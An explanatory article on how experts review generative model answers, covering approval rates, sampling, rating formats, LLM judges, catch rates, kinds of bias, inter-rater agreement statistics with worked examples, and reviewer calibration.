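# Human review of generative model answers: reviewer calibration, feedback loops and the detection of bias

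## What expert review of generated answers involves

In expert review, a person who knows a subject judges or corrects an answer written by a generative model, a program that composes new text in reply to a request. The models that organisations review are mostly large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The reviewer might be a doctor reading a draft reply to a patient or a supervisor at an advice charity. Reviewers often work from a rubric, which is a written set of criteria with a rating scale. Organisations rely on reviewers to keep wrong answers from reaching people, to find out how good a system is, and to gather corrections that might improve it. A review that serves one of these purposes well can be useless for another.

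### From question to record

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer common patient questions, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting drafts from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One question about cataract surgery was whether surgeons put a needle in the eye. The first sentence of the draft wrongly said that they do not. One doctor changed it to say that surgeons do use needles for some steps. Another, who could alter the draft only by giving the model instructions, told it to remove the sentence. Both edits removed the false statement, but only the first gave the true answer to the patient and to anyone who studies the correction later.

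Those answers went to other doctors for rating. In a live service, answers go to users after review. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a seven-week trial in five UK secondary schools, where a Google model drafted chat messages to pupils who had got a mathematics question wrong. Seventeen experienced teachers supervised the model, and the platform sent each message only after a teacher had approved the draft, edited it or written a new one. Caddy, an assistant for advisers at the British charity Citizens Advice, has a stricter rule. According to its documentation, *Introducing Caddy*, the adviser who asked the question sees the answer only if a supervisor approves it, and otherwise sees the supervisor's comments.

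The last step is to keep a record. The tutoring platform logged every draft, what the teacher did with it and the message that the pupil received. An organisation that keeps only the final text cannot tell whether the reviewer approved the draft unchanged or rewrote it. It also needs to know what produced the draft. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the case of a hospital assistant that drafts visit notes. If its follow-up plans turn out badly, investigators need to know which version of the assistant, standing instructions and settings produced each draft, and when these changed. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) applies the same idea to training data, linking each answer to its rubric scores and edit history. Corrections may then go back into the system through its prompts, source documents or training, which makes the process a feedback loop.

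### Approving, sampling and testing

In review before release, the reviewer decides whether a single answer goes to the person who asked. Services that work this way tend to report how often reviewers approve the answers. The supervising teachers passed 74.4% of the drafts without any edit. According to a government summary of the *Caddy* trial, supervisors could pass on 80% of answers without revision, and it took about four minutes to get from question to checked reply. In Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters*, debt advisers found over 45% of drafted letters ready to send and a further 47% in need of only minimal edits. These acceptance rates give some indication of how much writing the tools save, but they equal accuracy only if the reviewers missed no errors and changed nothing that was already right.

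Reviewers sample answers after release to decide whether the service should continue and what needs to change. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, had given its clinicians an LLM that commented on their notes during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the quality team then drew 100 cases at random and read the notes before the comment, the comment itself and the final notes. The team scored the comments from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding), and gave 64 fives, 21 fours and 14 threes; one case had too little documentation to score. The review came too late to help those 100 patients, but the team learned from it that clinicians often ignored correct advice, and Penda rebuilt the tool to run in the background without waiting for a request. The sample was too small to rule out rare harm, because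 finding no harmful comments among 99 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 3%.

How an organisation picks its sample matters as much as the sample's size. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes tracking the percentage of factual errors that experts find in sampled outputs. A random sample can support such a figure, but a set of answers chosen because they looked suspicious cannot. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), from the UK's Government Digital Service, describes live monitoring of its chatbot, which answers from official guidance. The monitoring flags possible problems for people to read. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the error rate among flagged answers is not an estimate of the rate among the rest.

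The third use is scoring a fixed test set, where reviewers judge different systems' answers to the same questions. The scores help people choose between systems, or between an old version and a new one. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians scored draft replies to 51 messages from cancer patients and preferred those of two hospital-run systems to those of Epic, a supplier of medical records software. *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models* has a typical design, in which three specialists took a training session and then separately rated 120 answers in random order, without knowing which model had written which.

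Using a fixed set of questions makes the comparison fair, but it also means the result becomes outdated. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of them Google employees, warn in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that real questions often differ dramatically from those in test sets, and that people change how they ask as they get used to a system. A good score on 51 old messages is therefore a reason to choose one drafting tool over another, but it does little to justify sending new replies unread. The cancer study concludes that clinicians must still check replies before patients get them.

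### What each form of judgement keeps

Reviewers can record a judgement in several forms, and the choice of form affects the result. The most common is a rating of the whole answer, typically on a five-point scale. It is quick and gives a number that an organisation can average, but it does not show where the fault lies. A long answer with one dangerous sentence and an answer that is mediocre throughout can both receive a 3.

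Marking each sentence separately shows where in an answer a problem occurs. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians judge 300 answers to real patient questions, 100 each from human doctors, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The physicians rated some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence. Sentence marking raised their agreement on correctness from 0.74 to about 0.9, on a coefficient that corrects for chance agreement. Agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, presumably because a sentence's relevance depends on the rest of the answer. Sentence marking also took nearly twice as long (460 seconds per answer against 239), although marking a sample of three sentences brought the time back down.

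The rating method also changed the ranking. When reviewers rated whole answers, the human doctors' answers scored 0.78 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two models' scored 0.92 and 0.93. When they rated each sentence, the doctors' answers scored 0.99, level with GPT-4 and above Llama. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the physician reviewers had mistaken length for substance, since the doctors wrote shorter answers. That seems plausible, but rating individual sentences doesn't capture what an answer leaves out. Agreement on whether an answer communicated risks, which is largely a judgement about omissions, stayed low under both methods.

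Comparing two answers is easier for the reviewer, who only has to say which is better. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), a paper on judging search results, notes that such preferences give better agreement than separate scores and that developers use them to tune LLMs. But a preference only ranks the answers, so if both contain the same wrong dose, it doesn't record the error.

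Rewriting records the most, because it produces an answer that the reviewer was willing to stand by, but it doesn't record the reason for each change. Across the answers that the Indian eye surgeons edited, Sharma and colleagues counted 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content, 63 deletions of surplus detail, 43 additions and nine rewordings. In the tutoring trial, 44.3% of edits adjusted the pace of the conversation, often because a pupil was losing patience with repeated questions. An edit is therefore weak evidence of an error. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) estimates the deletions and additions that a draft would need, which is a fair guide to workload but a misleading one to seriousness, because changing "No" to "Yes" reverses the advice by altering only three characters.

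### User ratings and LLM judges

User feedback is a cheaper source of judgement that often appears alongside expert review, but it measures something different. In Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), 73% of surveyed app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, while subject experts and automated tools together put the accuracy of its answers at 90%. Users can be disappointed by an accurate answer if they wanted to talk to an adviser, or pleased with a fluent wrong one if they can't check it. Because people mostly ask about things they don't know, Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues think complaints are unlikely to be enough for monitoring a health system. Outside specialists can fill some of the gap. The tax advice group LITRG tested the released chatbot, and its article *New GOV.UK chatbot* advises people to check the underlying guidance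 even when an answer sounds confident.

The other source is an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. It can score far more answers than any panel. In the CQA-Eval experiment, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other on correctness and relevance, but less well on risks. LLM judges tend to favour long answers and answers like their own. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that when they compare two answers, they tend to prefer the assertive, wordy or flattering one. They may also get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. In a later and larger Penda study, physicians who rated visits found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the AI tool, while GPT-4.1's ratings of the study's visits showed a 22% reduction. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) adds that most evidence for such judges comes from archived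 cases, and recommends periodic re-validation. That requires expert judgements, so an LLM judge can extend a panel's work but still depends on it.

### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

Whether review works depends on how reviewers handle both faulty and sound answers. The counts below are invented and describe a reviewer who reads 1,000 answers, 50 of which are faulty.

| | Faulty answers | Sound answers | Total |
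|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags or corrects the fault | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| Reviewer passes the answer | 20 | 912 | 932 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of faulty answers that the reviewer flags or corrects, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that the reviewer wrongly flags, here 38 of 950, or 4%. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of review when faults are rare. This reviewer is right on 942 of the 1,000 answers, but a colleague who passed everything unread would be right on 950 and catch no faults.

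The top of the first column is hard to fill in in practice, because someone must know which answers were faulty, including those that the reviewer passed. An organisation can plant known errors in the queue, or have a second expert carefully check a sample of approved answers. In the tutoring trial, teachers approved 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts unchanged and altered 926. They later rechecked only the altered drafts and found five factual errors and nothing harmful, which LearnLM Team and Eedi report as an error rate of 0.1% of all drafts. Any errors in the 2,691 approved drafts would not have been counted, so five is a minimum and the trial gives no catch rate.

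### Three things that people call bias

"Bias" has at least three meanings in this field, and any of these kinds of bias can make a review go wrong. An answer shows social bias when it treats or portrays people unfairly by group, such as race, sex or age. The rating scheme of Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues has a two-part item for social bias. The first part covers stereotyped, discriminatory or exclusionary language, which a reviewer can see in a single answer. The second covers answers that vary inappropriately between groups. To judge this, a reviewer must compare the answers to a counterfactual pair of questions, which differ only in, say, the patient's sex.

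It can be fair to give different groups different advice. One of the Indian surgeons pointed out that advice on swimming after surgery should depend on whether the patient swims in a village well or a city pool. Reviewers need local knowledge to decide which differences are appropriate, and their own prejudices can bias that judgment. If a draft plays down a woman's pain and the reviewer shares the assumption behind it, the reviewer will see nothing wrong with it.

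Automation bias, the third, is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. It need not involve social groups. Another of the surgeons read a draft that allowed patients to wash their hair after one week. His own advice was two weeks, but he left the draft alone because it was "not completely wrong". A reviewer without any prejudice can approve a socially biased answer in the same way, and better instructions about fairness might do little to prevent this. From here on, "bias" by itself means social bias.

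### Who the reviewers are

The most complete account of current practice comes from health care. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026), a scoping review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, covers 71 studies from 2023 to July 2025 in which people assessed LLM answers. All but one tested ChatGPT, mostly in versions that newer models have surpassed, so the review is a better guide to how people evaluate answers than to how well models perform.

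In 51 of the 71 studies, every reviewer was a clinician from the same specialty. Nine studies, all on public health information, mixed clinicians with other people such as patients or students. Panels were small, with one or two reviewers in 22 studies, three to five in 25, and six or more in 21. The other three studies did not fully report who the reviewers were. With two reviewers, one person's habits make up half the result. Larger panels are hard to recruit. *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, a Brazilian study, reports that 1,111 invitations led to 134 consents, and that 72 of those who consented never completed an evaluation.

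Five of the 71 studies did not define the qualities that their reviewers rated. The definitions in the others conflicted, so "usefulness" could mean relevance in one study and clarity in another. Only two studies used a validated instrument alone. Some had clinicians judge how understandable or empathetic an answer would seem to patients, though patients are arguably the experts on this. Studies also often fail to report agreement between reviewers. Bologna and colleagues found that only four of 14 expert-rated studies of medical question answering reported it.

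Yang and colleagues grouped the qualities that reviewers rated into six categories: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. Fairness between groups of patients is not one of them. They left out criteria specific to individual studies, so a few panels may have been asked about fairness, but it was not common enough to be given a category. Even the potential for harm, which falls under safety, was a criterion in only 12 of the 71 studies.

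## Agreement between reviewers and how it is measured

Agreement is how often, or how closely, reviewers give the same judgement on the same answer. If two doctors judge a drafted answer differently, what happens to it depends on which of them reviews it. Organisations can measure agreement without knowing which answers are right, so it is much easier to obtain than a catch rate. But there are several ways to calculate it, and the same ratings can score near 0 by one method and near 1 by another. The gap is widest when reviewers are looking for something rare, as they often are when they check for social bias.

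### One set of ratings, several results

Suppose two reviewers check 100 answers for bias. Both flag the same 2 answers, each flags 4 more that the other passes, and neither flags the remaining 90. They give the same judgement on 92 answers, so percent agreement is 92%.

Much of that agreement would have happened anyway. Each reviewer flagged 6 answers, and two people who picked 6 answers each by drawing lots would still agree on about 89 of the 100, nearly all of them passes. Chance-corrected coefficients allow for this, and most of them have the same form:

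coefficient = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Here A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative number means less than chance. The coefficients differ mainly in how they calculate E.

| Measure | Formula | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | A = answers with the same judgement / all answers | A first look, alongside another measure |
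| Cohen's kappa | (A − E) / (1 − E), where E is the sum, over the categories, of one reviewer's share × the other's share | Two reviewers who both judge every answer |
| Randolph's kappa | (A − E) / (1 − E), where E = 1 / number of categories | Reviewers with no quota or expectation for any category |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected from the pooled ratings) | Any number of reviewers, missing ratings, any type of scale |
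| Gwet's AC1 | (A − E) / (1 − E), where E is the sum of p(1 − p) over the categories, divided by the number of categories minus one; p is a category's average share | Ratings that fall mostly into one category |
| Intraclass correlation | The share of variation in scores that comes from the answers | Numerical scores, especially averages |

For Randolph's kappa, E is the agreement expected if reviewers chose categories at random with equal probability. With two categories, E is 0.5 and kappa is (0.92 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.84. For Cohen's kappa, E depends on how often each reviewer used each category. It is 0.06 × 0.06 for answers that both flag plus 0.94 × 0.94 for answers that both pass, or about 0.887, which gives a kappa of about 0.29.

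Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. The two reviewers made 200 judgements between them, 12 flags and 188 passes. Two judgements drawn at random from that pool would differ with a probability of 2 × 12 × 188 / (200 × 199), or 0.113. The reviewers differed on 8% of the answers, so alpha is 1 − 0.08/0.113, or about 0.29. This matches Cohen's kappa because both reviewers judged every answer and flagged equally often. Unlike kappa, alpha also works when reviewers see different, partly overlapping sets of answers, as they would on a rota.

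For AC1, E is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.113, and the coefficient is about 0.91. The statistician Kilem Gwet reasoned that reviewers guess only when an answer is hard to classify, and that few answers can be hard if nearly all of them fall in one category. So when flags are rare, almost all of the agreement is attributed to chance under Cohen's kappa, and almost none of it under AC1.

### Why rare flags pull the coefficients apart

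All of these results are calculated correctly. AC1 is high because both reviewers would give a typical answer the same label. Cohen's kappa is low because the reviewers mostly flagged different answers. One flagged 6, and the other confirmed only 2 of them. This difference between the coefficients would disappear if flags and passes were equally common. For example, if 46 answers were flagged by both reviewers, 4 by each alone and 46 by neither, percent agreement would still be 92%, each reviewer would confirm 46 of the other's 50 flags, and all four coefficients would be 0.84.

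In bias review, flagged answers matter more than typical ones. For example, one of the two reviewers might stop reading and pass every answer, while the other still flags 6.

| | Both reviewers read | One passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 92% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

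Percent agreement, Randolph's kappa and AC1 all go up, so an organisation that used any of them as its target would reward reviewers for not looking. Cohen's kappa and alpha fall to about zero, which is the right warning, but they are very unstable with so few flags. If one reviewer had flagged one more of the answers that the other flagged, kappa would have been 0.42 instead of 0.29. It is therefore best to publish the four counts, so that readers can calculate any coefficient and the share of flags that a second reviewer confirmed.

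Reviewers can agree on a high percentage of judgements and still agree little more than they would by chance. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted to Japan part of HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with physician-written criteria for scoring the answers. In the same sitting, two physicians per case judged whether an answer met each criterion and checked whether the criteria themselves needed changing. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgements in the first task and 93.7% of 1,020 in the second. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.51 for the first task. In the second, at least one physician flagged 65 criteria, and the published counts imply that both flagged at most 3 of them, which puts kappa close to zero.

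Agreement coefficients can differ widely on the same ratings. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) asked two tax law experts to rate what a language model had extracted from Italian court decisions. The experts scored 28 summaries for form (readability and legal wording) on a five-point scale. Their scores were identical for 78.6% of the summaries and never differed by more than one point. AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scales, was 0.98, while Cohen's kappa was −0.11. The experts' average scores imply that one expert gave a 4 instead of a 5 to four summaries, and the other did so to two different ones.

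Piccioli and colleagues consider AC2 the more faithful figure, and it is for judging whether the summaries were generally good. But AC2 does not show that the two experts rated entirely different summaries as weaker, which would matter to anyone trying to find and fix those summaries. The experts disagreed more often about how general the extracted legal questions were, giving identical scores to only 64.3% of them. Yet kappa was higher for these ratings, at up to 0.48 depending on the weighting, because the experts used more of the scale and partly agreed on which questions deserved lower scores.

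Rare flags don't always produce a low kappa. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had five clinicians mark 252 chatbot answers about diabetic kidney disease as safe or potentially unsafe. A majority marked only 30 (11.9%) as potentially unsafe, yet Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two reviewers, was 0.854. If individual clinicians flagged at about that rate, a second clinician would have confirmed roughly 87% of the first one's flags. The clinicians mostly found the same answers even though the fault was uncommon, although a low kappa on a rare fault is sometimes excused as a statistical artefact.

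### What averaging does and does not fix

When reviewers give numerical scores, the usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers, as the reviewers see them. The rest comes from reviewers being harsher or kinder than one another, or reacting differently to a particular answer. One version applies to a single reviewer's score and another to the average score of a panel.

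The five clinicians in the kidney disease study also scored the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5. The ICC was 0.647 for one clinician and 0.902 for the average of all five. The Spearman-Brown formula connects the two figures:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one reviewer, k is the number of reviewers and R is the reliability of their average. With r = 0.647 and k = 5, R = 3.235 / 3.588 = 0.902. For the empathy scores, where the reliability of one clinician is 0.552, the same formula gives 0.860 for five, which is also what Yu and colleagues found.

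Averaging reviewers' scores makes them more reliable because individual quirks partly cancel out. In the accuracy scores, differences between answers made up 64.7% of the variation and everything else 35.3%. Averaging five independent reviewers leaves the differences between answers unchanged and divides the rest by five, to about 7.1%. Differences between answers then account for 90% of the remaining variation (64.7 out of 71.8). The first few extra reviewers help most. A second would raise reliability from 0.65 to 0.79, and a third to 0.85.

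Averaging did not make the individual clinicians more consistent. The panel's average score had a reliability of 0.902, but the figure for a single clinician's scores was still 0.647, below the 0.75 that Yu and colleagues treated as acceptable. Studies use panels, while in a live service one person usually decides. A hospital that relies on the 0.90 figure but has one nurse check each reply is using evidence from a different arrangement. If a study reports only the reliability of the average, a reader can calculate the single-reviewer figure as r = R / (k − (k − 1) × R), where R is the reported reliability and k is the number of reviewers.

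Even the single-reviewer figure may be too high for a service that uses only one model. The ICC rises when the answers vary more, and the kidney disease study compared six chatbots whose median accuracy scores ranged from 3.6 to 4.8. Answers from one chatbot would probably be more alike, so the same clinicians would get a lower ICC even if their scoring habits didn't change.

The coefficient also does not show which panel member disagrees with the others. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a way to find out. Three senior physicians judged the same 159 answers, and the researchers compared each physician with the shared judgement of the other two. A fourth physician decided wherever those two disagreed. An organisation could do the same with a sample of its own answers, and would learn more about reviewers who work alone than it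 could from any panel average.

### Where reviewers disagree

Reviewers tend to agree about things they can point to in the text. In the kidney disease study, single-clinician reliability was about 0.85 for a checklist that asks whether an answer names its author, sources, funding and date. It was 0.68 for a score of overall quality and 0.55 for empathy. The two tax experts in the legal study made lists, which need a different measure because nobody can count the items that neither expert listed. The F1 score avoids that count by doubling the number of items the lists share and dividing by the lists' combined length. It was 97.1% for the legal references that mattered to a question, but 88.1% for the questions themselves, because one expert divided the decisions into more questions than the other.

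Harm can be especially hard to agree on. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, Gandini, Lindskog and colleagues (2026) had five experts rate chatbot answers about bone stress injuries, which athletes get from repeated impact. Agreement, measured by AC2, was between 0.72 and 0.86 for accuracy, completeness, understanding, reasoning, clarity and trust, but only 0.29 for harm. Most of the scores were 4s and 5s, which tends to raise AC2, so the high figures need some caution, but the low figure is harder to dismiss. Gandini and colleagues suggest that judgments of harm depend on context and on each clinician's own sense of risk, and a surgeon may well worry about different harms than a physiotherapist.

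The wording of the scale may have contributed too. The experts rated every quality from 1, "very poor", to 5, "excellent", but the definition of harm described bad outcomes such as misinformation and stereotypes, so a reviewer could have taken a 5 for harm to mean either very safe or very harmful. The clinicians in the kidney disease study, who agreed so well on safety, chose only between safe and potentially unsafe, had a guideline-based reference for each question, and practised together beforehand. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered most.

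A study of emotional support found a similar gap in agreement between what is on the surface of an answer and what it implies. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 to answer people who had written about their troubles on Reddit. Two clinically trained reviewers then rated 60 of the answers. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for "Soothe" (comfort and reassurance), 0.69 for "Reframe" (offering another way to see the situation) and 0.40 for "Endorse" (accepting the user's own account of what caused the problem or who is to blame).

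A warm sentence can acknowledge that someone feels wronged or agree that they were wronged, and the wording is often nearly the same. The rarity of endorsement is not a good explanation for the low kappa, because Chi and colleagues deliberately included answers from across the range of endorsement. The sample was small, though, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.64, so the two reviewers may have agreed reasonably well or hardly at all.

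HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, provides a much larger set of judgements, all by physicians. It has 5,000 conversations and involved 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements in which 186 of these physicians decided whether an answer met a criterion. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases, most of which had only two physicians. Since the physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, which makes kappa roughly 0.37.

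Borgohain and Mariathas report OpenAI's range for agreement between physicians as 55% to 75%. This can't be plain agreement across the whole set, because the physicians were unanimous in 77.5% of cases. The range probably refers to macro-F1, which ran from 0.57 to 0.73 across the benchmark's themes. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer judgement counts as much as the more common one. In the example of the two bias reviewers, F1 is 0.33 for flags and 0.96 for passes, so macro-F1 is 0.65.

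A macro-F1 of 0.57 is only slightly better than guessing, which scores about 0.5. When two reviewers use each category as often as each other, macro-F1 equals (1 + kappa) / 2, so the HealthBench range corresponds to a kappa between 0.14 and 0.46. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compares two groups of physicians in China on 82,500 matched judgements and reports macro-F1 between 0.71 and 0.84, depending on which model wrote the answers. By the same formula, that is a kappa of about 0.41 to 0.67. Many of the disputed answers were plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. Some physicians presumably gave credit for implied content and others didn't.

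A few harsh or lenient reviewers appear to explain little of the disagreement in the HealthBench data. Differences in the physicians' general strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and leaving out the seven most unusual physicians reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from particular combinations of physician, answer and criterion, or from inconsistency, which the data cannot separate because no physician judged the same case twice.

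Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain. They apparently find it easier to agree on how an answer should handle an open medical question than on what it should do when the patient has left out something important. This is useful when deciding what to show reviewers, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

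### High agreement and shared mistakes

When two reviewers disagree on a yes-or-no question of fact, one of them is wrong. The 8 disagreements in the bias example therefore mean that at least 8 of the 200 judgements are wrong. But agreement does not guarantee that both reviewers are right. Suppose that 10 of the 90 answers that neither reviewer flagged play down women's pain, and that both reviewers share the assumption behind those answers. Percent agreement is still 92%, kappa 0.29 and AC1 0.91, because the formulas use only the reviewers' judgements. If the reviewers had agreed on every answer, each coefficient would be 1, and the ten biased answers would still have passed review.

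The overlap between reviewers can be used to estimate how many biased answers both of them missed, provided that every flag was right and the reviewers worked independently. Each reviewer found 2 of the other's 6, which suggests that each caught a third of the biased answers. There would then be 18 biased answers in total, 8 of which both reviewers missed. If there are answers that neither reviewer is able to see as biased, their misses are not independent, and the true number could be much higher.

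Reviewers can agree and still be wrong if they all apply the same faulty criterion. Hisada and colleagues found such a criterion in a machine translation of HealthBench into Japanese. It belongs to a conversation about sudden chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, and rewards answers that tell the user to call the Brazilian emergency numbers, which the translation left unchanged. Using this criterion, a language model grader failed all 54 answers from 18 models. When the criterion was corrected to Japan's emergency number, 119, the grader passed 48 of them. Human reviewers who followed the translated criterion literally would also have agreed on all 54 answers and been wrong about 48.

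Such errors also had causes other than translation. One of the original HealthBench criteria deducted eight points from answers that told the user what to do as the ambulance arrived, even though this is good advice. Physicians could agree perfectly that an answer met this criterion, and the deduction would still be a mistake.

Reviewers can also share a mistake that the rubric did not cause. The physicians who seem to have mistaken length for substance in the experiment by Bologna and colleagues still agreed quite well on correctness, so if length misled them, it misled them in the same direction. A larger panel would not have helped, because averaging removes only errors that differ between reviewers. A shared preference for long answers can even raise the ICC, since it leads reviewers to rank the answers similarly.

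Majority votes have the same limitation. Chi and colleagues also gave the emotional support answers to members of the public, about three per answer. The majority missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both clinically trained reviewers had identified. The public reviewers agreed little with one another (the ICC for endorsement was 0.08), so this was not a confident shared error. But anyone who saw only the majority's verdicts would have concluded that those 12 instances contained no endorsement.

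## Calibrating reviewers to a common standard

Reviewer calibration aims to reduce the differences between reviewers that agreement figures can reveal. An organisation tries to get its reviewers to apply the same rubric in the same way, and later checks that they still do.

"Calibration" has another meaning in statistics and machine learning. A person's confidence is well calibrated if it matches their accuracy. For example, they are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. Reviewers can feel sure of their ratings without sharing a standard. The physicians in the experiment by Bologna and colleagues were about equally confident when rating whole answers (3.37 out of 5) and single sentences (3.40), yet they agreed far better on relevance when they rated whole answers. From here on, "calibration" means reviewer calibration.

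### Severity, inconsistency and drift

Reviewers can depart from a common standard in several ways, which need different remedies. In this invented example, a panel agrees on scores from 1 to 5 for five answers, and each of three reviewers then scores the same answers alone.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's agreed score | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
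| Severe reviewer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Inconsistent reviewer | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Drifting reviewer, January | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Drifting reviewer, June | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

The severe reviewer takes a point off every answer. She still ranks the answers correctly, and adding a point to each of her scores would correct them. But if the service releases only answers that score 3 or more, she holds back Answer 3, which the panel would have released. The inconsistent reviewer has the right average, so a manager who compares averages won't notice a problem. No fixed correction would help with his scores. The drifting reviewer matched the panel in January and was a point more lenient by June. If she is the only reviewer, the organisation may mistake her leniency for an improvement in its model.

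Testing programmes can estimate severity with the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives it in this form, for people who sit a test:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − λ − τ_k

Here P_k is the probability that a reviewer gives score k, θ is the person's ability, δ is the difficulty of the question, λ is the reviewer's severity, and τ_k is the threshold between scores k − 1 and k. For generated answers, θ would stand for the quality of the system that wrote them. Suppose reviewers only pass or fail answers, and θ − δ − τ is 1. A reviewer of average severity (λ = 0) then has a 73% chance of passing the answer, a harsh reviewer (λ = 1) has a 50% chance, and a lenient one (λ = −1) has an 88% chance.

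The model can distinguish a harsh reviewer from one who happened to receive poor answers, but only if reviewers rate some of the same answers. Which end of the rating scale counts as "severe" also needs checking. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the model to hate speech, a severe rater is one who labels fewer comments as hateful.

Adjusting for severity isn't always worthwhile, since differences in severity explained very little of the disagreement in the HealthBench data. Many versions of the model also assume that reviewers are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that even versions without that assumption usually treat severity and consistency as unaffected by the order in which reviewers work, which rules out drift.

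Drift is hard to distinguish from inconsistency with only one repeated rating. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate AI-generated research ideas in two sessions, typically about three weeks apart. Both sessions included the same human-written idea, and the researchers did not know that it would return. Their scores for it rose by an average of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). The intraclass correlation between a researcher's two scores was only 0.59. One person's score had to change by about 4.4 points before it could be confidently treated as a real change of view. Despite the paper's title, these results are better evidence of inconsistency than of drift.

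### From a draft rubric to a later recheck

Calibration starts with a written rubric, and many rubrics are poor. *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (Ruan, Wang and Wan, 2024) reports at least one defect in 77.09% of the 227 sets of guidelines it covers. The guidelines came from papers at three language technology conferences between 2020 and 2022. Of 677 papers related to human evaluation, only 202 came with published instructions for evaluators. Trained college students checked each set of guidelines for eight types of defect. The most common were ambiguous definitions and rating scales with unexplained points. Others included a lack of rules for unusual cases and wording that favoured one result.

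Those guidelines were for research on generated text, so the rate may differ for rubrics in hospitals or law firms. But similar defects occur elsewhere, such as the ambiguous harm scale in the bone injury study.

Once the rubric is drafted, reviewers rate a shared set of answers independently. They discuss their ratings only afterwards, because talking earlier would hide the differences the exercise is meant to find. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for investment advice, followed this order. Domain experts revised a draft guideline with example answers, then two annotators labelled a pilot set without seeing each other's labels. The team used the disagreements to refine the guideline and repeated the pilot until agreement was stable.

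Revising the rubric matters more than discussing the disagreement. Suppose two nurses disagree about whether a reply is complete if it doesn't tell the patient when to come back. Discussion settles the question for that reply, but a rule in the rubric also settles it for later replies and for nurses who missed the discussion. ShiJianBench tested whether its guideline worked this way by giving it to two new annotators who hadn't helped write it. On 30 random conversations, their agreement was 0.9 for logic and 0.78 for realism.

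Reviewers then qualify on control items, answers whose correct rating the organisation has already settled. Ruan and colleagues required their students to pass a test of ten guidelines. They also checked each day's work and sent back any batch with less than 80% accuracy. This keeps standards up, but the students' agreement, a kappa of 0.722, may partly reflect how well they had learned what the researchers wanted.

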